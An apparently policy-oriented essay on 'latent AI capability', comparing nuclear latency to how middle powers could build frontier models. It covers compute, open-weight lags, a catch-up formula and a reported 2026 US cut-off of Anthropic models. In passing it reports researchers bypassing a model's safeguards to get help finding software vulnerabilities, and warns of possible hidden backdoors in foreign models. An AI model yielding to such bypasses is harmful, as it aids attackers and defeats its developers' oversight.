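# Latent AI capability: how quickly states outside the frontier could catch up in a crash program

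## Nuclear latency and the question it raises about AI

A country has nuclear latency if it has the means to build nuclear weapons quickly but has not built them. Japan is the standard example, with its reactors, plutonium, enrichment plant and large engineering industry. Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina are in a similar position.

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a parallel question. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models, and other countries largely depend on them. But many of those countries are rich and technically able. Japan, Germany or one of the Gulf monarchies could put a great deal of money into a national program if its government decided it needed a leading model of its own. A proposal for European "AI latency" already borrows the nuclear term. How well the comparison holds depends on what makes a state latent.

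### How a state becomes latent

In *Influence Without Arms*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2024) describes three steps to making a deliverable bomb. A state first has to obtain fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, then turn it into a weapon, and finally fit the weapon to a missile or another delivery system. Specialists widely agree that the first step is by far the hardest, so a state that can make its own fissile material has already overcome most of the difficulty.

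There are two ways to make fissile material for a weapon. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, from less than 1 percent in natural uranium to 3 to 5 percent for an ordinary power reactor and about 90 percent for a weapon. Reprocessing extracts plutonium chemically from used reactor fuel. Both have civilian uses, so a country that builds either kind of plant to supply its power stations also gets the foundation of a weapons program. The remaining work requires physicists, metallurgists and explosives engineers, whom an advanced industrial country can usually find.

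Analysts often measure how close a state is to a uranium bomb by its "breakout time". RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, defines this as the time a country would need to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent purity, given its declared stocks and plants. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep breakout time at one year to give diplomats time to act. The measure doesn't include the time needed to build a weapon or a missile to carry it.

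Japan shows how much plutonium a civilian program can accumulate. According to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), the country had 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tons in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. Japan is less ready to build weapons than that comparison suggests, because most of the domestic stock is mixed with uranium, as powder or finished reactor fuel, and only about two-thirds of the plutonium consists of the isotopes that split most readily. Japan also isn't adding to the stock by reprocessing at home. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan* lists the large plant at Rokkasho as under construction and the older one at Tokai as under decommissioning. Japan's plutonium latency therefore depends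 on its existing stock and on people who know how to handle it.

Informed estimates of how soon Japan could have a nuclear weapon differ by a factor of about four, even though Japan publishes its plutonium accounts to the kilogram and admits inspectors. Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites a 1999 US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that Japan could build a crude device within a year, and adds that some analysts would say two years and others less than six months. Commentators sometimes say Japan is a turn of the screwdriver away from a weapon, which Fuhrmann calls a bit of an exaggeration.

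Latent states also differ widely in how close they are to a bomb. Fuhrmann separates partial latency, where a state can produce fissile material in laboratory gram quantities, from full latency, where it can produce enough for at least one weapon. Lodgaard, reviewing the book, reports that between 1939 and 2012 thirteen countries stopped at partial latency, ten stopped at full latency, and another ten acquired nuclear weapons. Latent states outnumbered armed ones in virtually every year of that period. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015), which used an earlier version of the data, counted 31 countries where the book counts 33. The newer count draws on a search for every enrichment and reprocessing site ever built, about 250 in all. On either count, more than two-thirds of the countries that acquired the sensitive technology never acquired a bomb.

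 Put plainly, ten of the 33 armed themselves and 23 did not.

Some scholars doubt that anyone can measure latency in general. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2010) asked how quickly a government could develop a weapon if it chose to, given its expertise and technology. He called this the nuclear latency question. Sagan complained that political scientists had often ignored the technical facts of the fuel cycle, while technical writers had often ignored the politics that affect whether a state can use what it has. According to Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, Sagan concluded that any general measure would probably be illusory. His conclusion applies to a single index for all countries and doesn't rule out estimates for individual countries, provided that they include the politics.

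### Capability and intent

A latent state may not want a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members the right to peaceful nuclear technology, a right that RSIS reads as covering enrichment for civilian purposes. Fuhrmann (2026) observes in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that everyone understands that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan could build a bomb quickly, but that few if any foreign observers think they are trying to. In June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use.

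However, a state's intent can change faster than its nuclear facilities can. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, surveyed Japanese strategic elites and found that a majority opposed acquiring nuclear weapons, but that this could change if South Korea acquired them or the United States reduced its military presence. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Беспринципная политика* (2026), reported in December that the Japanese government meant to revise its three main security documents by the end of the year. The newspaper expects the revision to reopen Japan's long-standing rule against possessing, producing or bringing in nuclear weapons, which most Japanese support. Such a policy could bring a weapon closer even if the stockpile did not grow.

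Iraq had the opposite problem. In August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, Saddam Hussein started a crash program to build a crude nuclear device by April 1991. A crash program is a state-led effort that overrides normal budgets, permits and markets to reach a target as fast as possible. Fuhrmann considers the date ambitious but conceivable, because Iraq had spent much of the previous decade building nuclear infrastructure. The Gulf War ended several weeks before the deadline, and Fuhrmann thinks it unclear whether a few more months would have been enough.

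There are several courses between Japan's restraint and Iraq's rush. In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, Narang (2017) distinguished four ways states pursue the bomb: hedging, sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding. Most earlier research was about why states pursue it. A state that hedges prepares the means for a later program but puts off the decision to start it. Narang's 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* divides hedging into three kinds, according to the threat a state faces, the protection it has and its domestic politics.

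| Strategy | Circumstances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hedging | No acute threat; the state develops technology that keeps the option open | Brazil |
| Insurance hedging | An acute threat, but a great power has promised protection; the state prepares in case the promise fails | Japan |
| Hard hedging | An acute threat and no formal guarantee, but no domestic agreement on building a bomb | Sweden |
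| Sprinting | The state has decided to build, and is too strong for others to stop | Soviet Union |
| Sheltered pursuit | The state has decided to build, and a major power that finds it useful tolerates the program | Pakistan |
| Hiding | The state has decided to build, others could stop it, and it has no protector | South Africa |

In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang argues that only the United States and the Soviet Union really had programs like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that produced the first bombs, although people tend to picture every nuclear program that way. States that try to hide their programs usually fail. Other governments caught Iraq, Libya and Syria before they finished, and only South Africa finished in secret. Shaw points out that Narang studied only states that had at least explored getting nuclear weapons, so the theory cannot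 explain why most countries never did.

Insurance hedging is the strategy most relevant to AI. Japan can forgo a bomb as long as it trusts the American security guarantee, and its leaders have hinted at building one whenever that trust wavered. A country that relies on foreign AI models depends on its supplier in a somewhat similar way. Whether such latent power deters or provokes rivals is a separate dispute.

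### What a frontier AI model requires

The AI model behind a modern chatbot or software agent is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples. In later stages, it is trained on tasks, such as writing a working program, and each attempt is scored. The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time.

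The calculations run on specialized chips. A developer installs many thousands of them in data centers and links them with fast networks so they can work together on one model. Chips supply most of the compute, the computing power used for training, testing and running models. The chips and their cooling equipment need a large, steady supply of electricity. The developer needs data such as text, images and code, along with exercises for the later stages of training and reliable ways to mark the answers. It also needs researchers and engineers who can choose a design, notice when training is going wrong and keep a very large cluster of machines working.

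The training run that produces the released model is only a small part of the work. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for basic research, artificial training data and experiments, including what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run. The estimate covers one company in one year, but Epoch AI has since found that most research and development compute at other laboratories also goes to research and experiments.

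Given this ratio, a government that budgeted only for the final run could set its research budget about ten times too low if it had to discover everything else for itself. But Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works from frontier developers could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. How much of the exploration a new program could skip is one of the main uncertainties in estimating its speed.

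A state would still need compute after training a model. Unlike a finished bomb, which can sit in storage, a model uses chips and electricity every time someone uses it, so a state that wanted its ministries, laboratories and companies to rely on a national model would need enough capacity for all of them. Spending on compute has also grown since 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

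### Who is at the frontier

As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models that outsiders can use, which make up the public frontier. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released, and this internal frontier is harder for outsiders to observe. China comes next, and its developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models trail those of the American leaders by some months.

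Chinese developers have stayed that close with far less compute. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one recent year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, came near OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. Efficiency can evidently make up for part of a chip shortage, at least for teams that already have the skill.

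Owning chips is not enough to put a company at the frontier. SpaceX built data centers rapidly and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the hardware therefore serves other users and purposes, but a foreign government could not necessarily get hold of it.

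The middle powers, meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China, are outside the frontier. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for frontier developers in these countries, using a threshold from Californian law that counts a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. France and Canada came closest, with Mistral AI and Cohere respectively. Both companies train general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute was below the threshold as of 30 July 2026. Crossing it would not have put either company level with the leading developers, because the threshold does not rise as they advance.

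Japan already has plutonium, the scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon, in storage. A state that wanted a frontier model would have to bring together chips, power, data and experienced people, and whichever took longest to obtain could hold up the rest. Applied to AI, Sagan's question is how long a capable state outside the frontier would need to reach it if its government decided to mobilize, and what would slow it down.

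## Defining latent AI capability and the target it is measured against

In May 2026, the policy researchers Ward-Jackson and McBride proposed "AI latency" for Europe in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier but must be able to build a "good enough" model quickly if it suddenly loses access to the best foreign ones. They liken this to surge capacity, a peacetime arms industry's ability to raise output fast in a war.

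Their proposal is a middle course. Some Europeans want a complete set of home-grown digital technology, at an estimated cost of $300 billion over ten years. Others, among them the economist Luis Garicano, think Europe should concentrate on using AI and let other countries build it. Ward-Jackson and McBride accept Garicano's economics but object that a continent that only buys AI has nothing to fall back on. They list five things that a coalition of willing countries would need:

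1. a flagship program, housed in a permanent laboratory, that adapts open-weight models and practices distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one);
2. shared datasets, and enough compute on European soil for serious training runs;
3. people who know every stage of the work, from preparing data to deployment and safety;
4. governments that buy some open-source software and regularly switch between model suppliers, so that they could replace one in an emergency;
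5. an agreement on when to activate the rest.

Ward-Jackson and McBride fear that, without an agreed trigger, Europe would be unable to act just when it needed a replacement. They suggest an equivalent of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Possible triggers include sudden export restrictions and the loss of online access to a model that critical sectors use.

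Something similar happened a month later. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government had lifted the order by late October.

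The proposal doesn't specify how quickly a state must be able to catch up or how capable its model must be. It also covers two very different tasks. A government with spare chips could install a downloaded open-weight model in days, while training a model from scratch takes far longer. Defined more exactly, latent AI capability is a state's ability to produce a model of a stated level within a stated time after deciding to, given the inputs it could actually draw on. Catch-up time is the time from the government's decision to start until the program reaches its target. On this definition, a state can have latent capability for a modest target but be far from having it for an ambitious one.

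### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Compute is the closest counterpart to fissile material. It is expensive, few suppliers can provide it, and a government that can't get it has no obvious way around the shortage. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) examines what a coalition of middle powers would need to build a frontier laboratory. It points out that the supply of leading chips runs through one American company, Nvidia. Washington could therefore easily block sales to a rival program.

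Unlike plutonium, chips can be rented. Leicht says that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster. In Leicht's plan, a coalition could also rent chips and take over government supercomputers, so that its researchers could start work while it built its own data centers. However, the owner of the rented chips could end the arrangement.

Location also affects chips and plutonium differently. Japan could not quickly build a bomb with the plutonium it keeps in Britain and France, but a state can use chips in another country over a network connection until the owner or the host government cuts it.

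Chips also lose their value much faster than plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stockpile lasts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a cluster equal to 1 percent of one quarter's additions would equal about 0.06 percent of the additions in a quarter three years later. A government hedging by storing chips would have to keep replacing them. Trained people and grid connections should keep their value for longer.

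The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker for know-how. A state that wants a first nuclear bomb can aim for a design from the 1940s, whereas the methods for training leading AI models keep changing and companies guard them closely.

An AI program can use models built by others, an input with no good counterpart in a nuclear program. According to Leicht, AI agents already write and run much of the code inside leading laboratories, so a new program would want the best foreign agents to help it build domestic replacements. Leicht would budget $3 billion for them over the first 18 months, but notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for frontier model development. A state could therefore lose this help just when it decided to mobilize.

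The biggest difference for timing is that the goal in AI can move. The amount of uranium that counts as nuclear breakout does not rise when other countries improve their weapons, because a crude bomb is enough. But a model that equals the best in the world when its developers finish it may be second-best a month later.

### Which inputs a state can command

Some states that look strong on one input are hard to classify. If the chips in a country's large data centers belong to American companies, its government can rely only on those it could assign to a national program and keep running if the owners objected. Yet a count of chips by territory would rank the country high, and it would seem to meet Ward-Jackson and McBride's requirement of compute on home soil.

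A state could seize foreign-owned data centers on its territory. The owners would presumably stop providing software support and spare parts, and the US government could ban further sales. The machines might still run for a year or so, which could be long enough to train one useful model, but they would be a poor basis for trying to catch up with an advancing frontier over several years. How much of the foreign-owned compute to count therefore depends on the target and the time allowed.

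The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. These machines cannot train models, and the Netherlands would have to build factories before it could use them to make chips. The monopoly does give the country bargaining power, which it might use to get chips or access to models.

Even that is doubtful. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, Ward-Jackson writes that ASML gave Europe almost no leverage in the negotiations over chip export controls and drew more American pressure, because the United States could retaliate in security, finance and trade. Leicht thinks ASML's machines would work better as a threat if a whole coalition used them to protect its chip imports. Until a coalition tries this, it seems safer to count ASML's monopoly as a possible route to compute than as compute itself.

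Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION program adapts open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen by training them further. Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend it as an example for Europe. Such a program gives a country people who can run training jobs, and it could quickly produce a substitute for a foreign service. But its results depend heavily on the quality of a model that someone else trained. A country in this position resembles one with partial nuclear latency, which has laboratory experience but no production at scale.

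### Four possible targets

A government that says it wants "its own AI" could mean any of four things, and the catch-up times are far apart.

| Target | What the program has to produce | How the target moves |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate substitute | A model good enough to keep essential services going without foreign suppliers | Slowly, as needs and threats change |
| Fast follower | A series of models that stay a roughly constant time behind the frontier | As fast as the frontier |
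| Public frontier | A model level with the best that outsiders can use | With each major release |
| Internal frontier | A model level with the best that developers hold unreleased | Continuously, and mostly out of sight |

Ward-Jackson and McBride have an adequate substitute in mind as the target. Whether a substitute is adequate depends partly on how far the top models outperform free or inexpensive ones, which Winter-Levy and colleagues call the "frontier premium". When the premium is small, a ministry that switches to an older model loses little. In their Chokepoint World scenario, progress is fast and the premium is large. The leading companies learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, and the US government restricts the best systems.

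The premium also varies between uses. A slightly old model can summarize documents or answer routine questions about tax. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues that middle powers need frontier models where they compete directly with someone who has them, as in national security and markets where a small lead compounds. Even if last year's model worked well in a country's hospitals, it would be inadequate for defending the country's networks against attackers using this year's model.

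### Is a fast follower worth having?

Leicht thinks governments should not build a fast follower as a strategic project, because a country would not need one whether or not the United States restricts access to the best models. If the United States tightly controls them, and economic and military power depend on them, a country needs a frontier model, and one that is some months behind is not enough. If access stays open, the country can import the best models and spend its money on putting them to use.

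Leicht adds that following gets harder as access to frontier models closes. Developers outside the frontier can't distill a model they can't use, or infer how it works by watching it perform. Meanwhile, the leading companies use their own best agents to speed up their research, so the gap may widen by itself. Leicht sees some benefits in fast followers, which weaken American leverage a little and let users train a model on private data without revealing that data to a foreign company. Leicht would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, but not as a response to being cut off.

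*Against Comparative Advantage* describes access as a spectrum, whereas Leicht's dilemma, which the essay does not discuss, assumes that access is either open or shut. A supplier can limit how much a customer uses, slow down responses, or admit some institutions and exclude others. For example, the US treasury secretary reportedly told the Japanese government during a visit to Tokyo that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. A national model would give a country a fallback under any of these restrictions and, if it were decent, would help the country bargain for better terms. The essay therefore recommends having a national model that is always available, while keeping access to American systems as the priority.

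The June cut-off fits this account better than either half of the dilemma, since access disappeared with little warning and then came back. A national model a few months behind the frontier would have been useful in the meantime, but only if it had already existed. A crash program started on the day Washington issued the order would have produced nothing before the order was lifted. Short interruptions are therefore a reason to keep a working substitute, but they do little to justify a latent capability that takes years to activate.

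In a different reply to Leicht, Ward-Jackson accepts much of the analysis but worries that it amounts to a case for doing nothing, since no coalition is likely to find the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a frontier project would cost. He proposes that middle powers first pool their sources of leverage, including Dutch lithography, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy, and use them to negotiate for access. If that failed, the same coalition could go on to build a model. This plan is cheaper but runs the same risk that Washington will detach members one by one. It also doesn't save the fast-follower strategy, because it postpones building anything.

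Leicht's case is stronger if the cut-off is long and complete, because a follower would no longer be able to observe the frontier. How much that matters depends on how far behind today's followers are and how much of the frontier they can observe.

### The public frontier and the internal one

Open-weight models give the best evidence on followers, because outsiders can test them freely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores each major open-weight model on a common index and counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, but the open-weight lag then grew by 29 days because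 no better open-weight model appeared.

Other methods mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI used an index that combines many standard tests and found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the average rose to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of about 4.4 months.

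The lag also depends on the skill tested. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measured skill in computer security. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put the lag in that field at four to seven months. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

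All these figures may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. Three to seven months looks like a reasonable estimate of the lag on most published measures, with a longer lag on unfamiliar problems.

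A state that only needs a substitute can download a model a few months old and run it on whatever chips it has, but it cannot be sure that new models will remain available. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that Alibaba did not release the weights of its two latest Qwen models. It also warns that a Chinese model could contain a hidden backdoor that current methods would miss. The short lags were achieved by companies such as Moonshot that had already trained many models, so a new national team would start more than three months behind.

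The comparisons above cover only publicly available models, and the leading developers have better ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. In one result that has been made public, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

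Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* roughly measures the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. It compares the two groups day by day from late February to late September and finds an average gap of about five points on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The comparison uses a chart from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.

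On Epoch AI's own index, closed models led open ones by eight points when the lag was four to six months. If points on the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's employees were about two and a half to four months ahead of its customers. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the teams that built the models may have had them earlier. These numbers would put the best open-weight models roughly six to eleven months behind the internal frontier.

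Early access to a model can speed up development. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding product, as saying that the Astra model was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release and that it had brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux is praising his own company's product, but he describes the same mechanism as Leicht.

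Outsiders have trouble finding out where the internal frontier is. METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic, but the company still removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Because a government cannot observe the internal frontier, it cannot set a deadline for reaching it, so the public frontier is the more practical target for estimating catch-up time. A state that reached the public frontier would still be some months behind the leading companies' own staff.

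### A formula for catch-up time

A simple model of compute shows why a moving target matters so much. Suppose a leading developer has compute *F* on the day a government decides to start a crash program, and the developer's compute grows by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years it has *F* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

The state has nothing at first. After *D* years of building, it switches on a first cluster. Let *G* be the leading developer's compute on the day of the decision divided by the size of that cluster, so that the cluster provides *F*/*G*. From then on the state's compute grows by a factor *h* every year, and at time *t* it has (*F*/*G*) × *h*<sup>*t*−*D*</sup>. The state catches up when the two amounts are equal:

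*h*<sup>*t*−*D*</sup> = *G* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *t* gives the catch-up time:

***t* = (ln *G* + *D* ln *h*) / (ln *h* − ln *g*)**

Suppose the first cluster has a quarter of the compute the leader had at the decision (*G* = 4) and takes 18 months to build (*D* = 1.5). The state's compute then grows sixfold a year and the leader's threefold. The numerator is about 4.07, the denominator is about 0.69, and the state catches up after 5.9 years. If the frontier froze on the day of the decision (*g* = 1), catching up would take 2.3 years. The other rows below change one number at a time.

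| Case | *G* | *D* (years) | *h* | *g* | Catch-up time (years) | Growth needed after the first cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 5.9 | 2,550-fold |
| First cluster twice as large | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 4.9 | 425-fold |
| First cluster available at once | 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 36-fold |
| Frontier grows more slowly | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 284-fold |
| State grows more slowly | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 12.0 | 2.2 million-fold |
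| Frontier frozen | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 2.3 | 4-fold |

In the model's starting example, every extra year of construction adds about 2.6 years to the catch-up time, because the state loses a year of its own growth while the leader keeps growing. Doubling the first cluster saves just one year. Renting chips from the first day avoids the construction delay and cuts the catch-up time from nearly six years to two.

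Leicht also guesses that a coalition could deploy a frontier model within about two years of launch, under a plan that likewise starts with rented compute. The agreement is partly luck, because Leicht didn't use this formula and warns that the essay's compute figures could be off by a lot.

The last column of the table shows why 5.9 years should not be taken as a forecast. If chips became no more efficient, a first cluster drawing 100 megawatts would have to grow into one drawing about 255 gigawatts, whereas Leicht's whole coalition project would need five or six gigawatts. Better chips would reduce the figure, but are unlikely to bring it down to something one country could build in that time. The leader's compute would also have to grow about 640-fold over the same period, or threefold a year. That roughly matches the rise in OpenAI's compute spending between 2025 and 2026, but nobody knows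 whether any company can keep it up for six years, and the state would catch up sooner if the leaders slowed down.

The formula has no solution when *h* is less than or equal to *g*. A state whose compute grows more slowly than the leader's falls further behind each year. If its compute grows at the same rate, it becomes a fast follower in compute, staying a fixed time behind the leader. For example, if its first cluster is a quarter the size of the leader's compute and takes 18 months to build, and compute triples each year on both sides, the state stays about 2.8 years behind.

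The frozen-frontier result of 2.3 years is also the time the state would need to match the compute the leader had on the day of the decision, even if the leader keeps adding more. A government that would accept today's best model as an adequate substitute therefore needs much less time than one that wants to catch up with a leader that is still advancing.

Compute is only a loose proxy for capability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok 4, some 86 times as many. Yet Kimi scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and Grok scored 147. The estimate for Grok is speculative, and Kimi came out six months later, when its developers could draw on newer methods. Even so, the gap suggests that a skilled team can reach similar capability with much less compute. A state with plenty of chips but an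 inexperienced team could use more compute and get a weaker model.

The frontier can also advance faster than its compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, a state that matched the leader's compute on schedule could still be behind, because the leader would have had better models helping with its research all along.

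## What would make a government start a crash program

Catch-up time begins when a government decides to build a model. In the first stage, the finance ministry has to find the money, parliament usually has to approve it, and somebody needs the authority to sign contracts. In the starting example of the compute formula, six months of budget talks would add about 1.3 years to the total catch-up time.

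The government's decision to start a crash program takes time too, which adds a further delay before the program begins. Some emergencies shorten this delay. Leicht notes that Germany, which usually builds infrastructure slowly, built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 gas shock. But a gas shortage is easy to recognize, and a government would find it harder to be sure that it needed its own frontier model.

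### Three possible triggers

A government could plausibly start a crash program if it loses access to the foreign models it relies on, comes to believe that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, or sees an agreement to restrain AI development break down.

Losing access to a model is an undeniable event with a clear date. However, the government's immediate need is an adequate substitute, which it can download. A cut-off therefore justifies a crash program only if the substitutes are much worse than the lost model and the government expects the cut-off to last.

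Fear of a rival's lead would push a government toward a much more ambitious target. Leicht argues that if frontier systems threatened the state's monopoly on violence and their owners became as powerful as any nation, any reasonable country would want its own frontier model, whatever the price. The rival could be an ally, since for most middle powers the country with the lead is the United States.

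Such a belief may be wrong, and it is hard to check because the leading companies keep their best models private. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that Americans have misread China in this way. After Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. A government that put the race above everything else would have wanted them to buy it.

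The fear may also come too late to be useful. In late November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). But in the compute formula's example, a new program needs 2.3 years even if the frontier does not advance. A leader who believed the envoy might reasonably conclude that a crash program would take too long, and bargain for access instead.

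The breakdown of an agreement has no precedent in AI, because no treaty limits the training of frontier models. But Graylin and Rosenwasser recall that the leading American companies argued for years that they could not slow down because China would not. A state that had held back under a treaty could make the same argument as soon as it suspected another party of cheating. It would also be tempted to act before it had proof, since waiting would give the cheater more time.

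### The cut-off of June 2026

Loss of access is the only trigger that has been tested in practice. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive computer security program. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government learned of their report.

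The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

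Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. On June 26 the US government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to the wider group of Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models, quicker warnings about misuse, and staff and compute for joint research. None of these promises gave allied governments a say in any future cut-off.

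Washington probably did not mean to punish its allies. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, argues that export control was the only legal tool immediately available and that the ban on foreigners was most likely a side effect. Leicht agrees that the harm to allies was unintended but finds this more worrying, because American officials had not seriously considered the effect on them. An ally can offer concessions to a supplier that is trying to pressure it, but it has less to bargain with if the supplier isn't thinking about it.

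The risk continued after July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, calls the American system a de facto licensing regime, with officials apparently making up the rules as they went.

### What governments did next

Politicians reacted within days. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those calling for AI sovereignty. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that figures in Britain and Canada also treated access to frontier models as critical infrastructure. More than 100 senior American and allied security experts asked Washington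 to lift the restrictions, but the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed.

Companies offered alternatives faster than governments did. The Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, and Japan's Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser see these releases as responses to the directive, though only the timing and marketing could have been, since such models can't be trained overnight. The quick supply of substitutes probably made a crash program seem less urgent.

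In Japan, Sakana's response was clearer than the government's. Two days after the directive, a rough tally by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) classed Japan and the European Union as neutral and Canada as opposed. The Gulf monarchies do not appear to have started a new program in response either. The United Arab Emirates already had its own model, K2-Think, but its developers built it on Alibaba's Qwen. Kahn notes that advisers to Andy Burnham, then likely to be Britain's next prime minister, were drafting a strategy to reduce dependence on large American technology companies.

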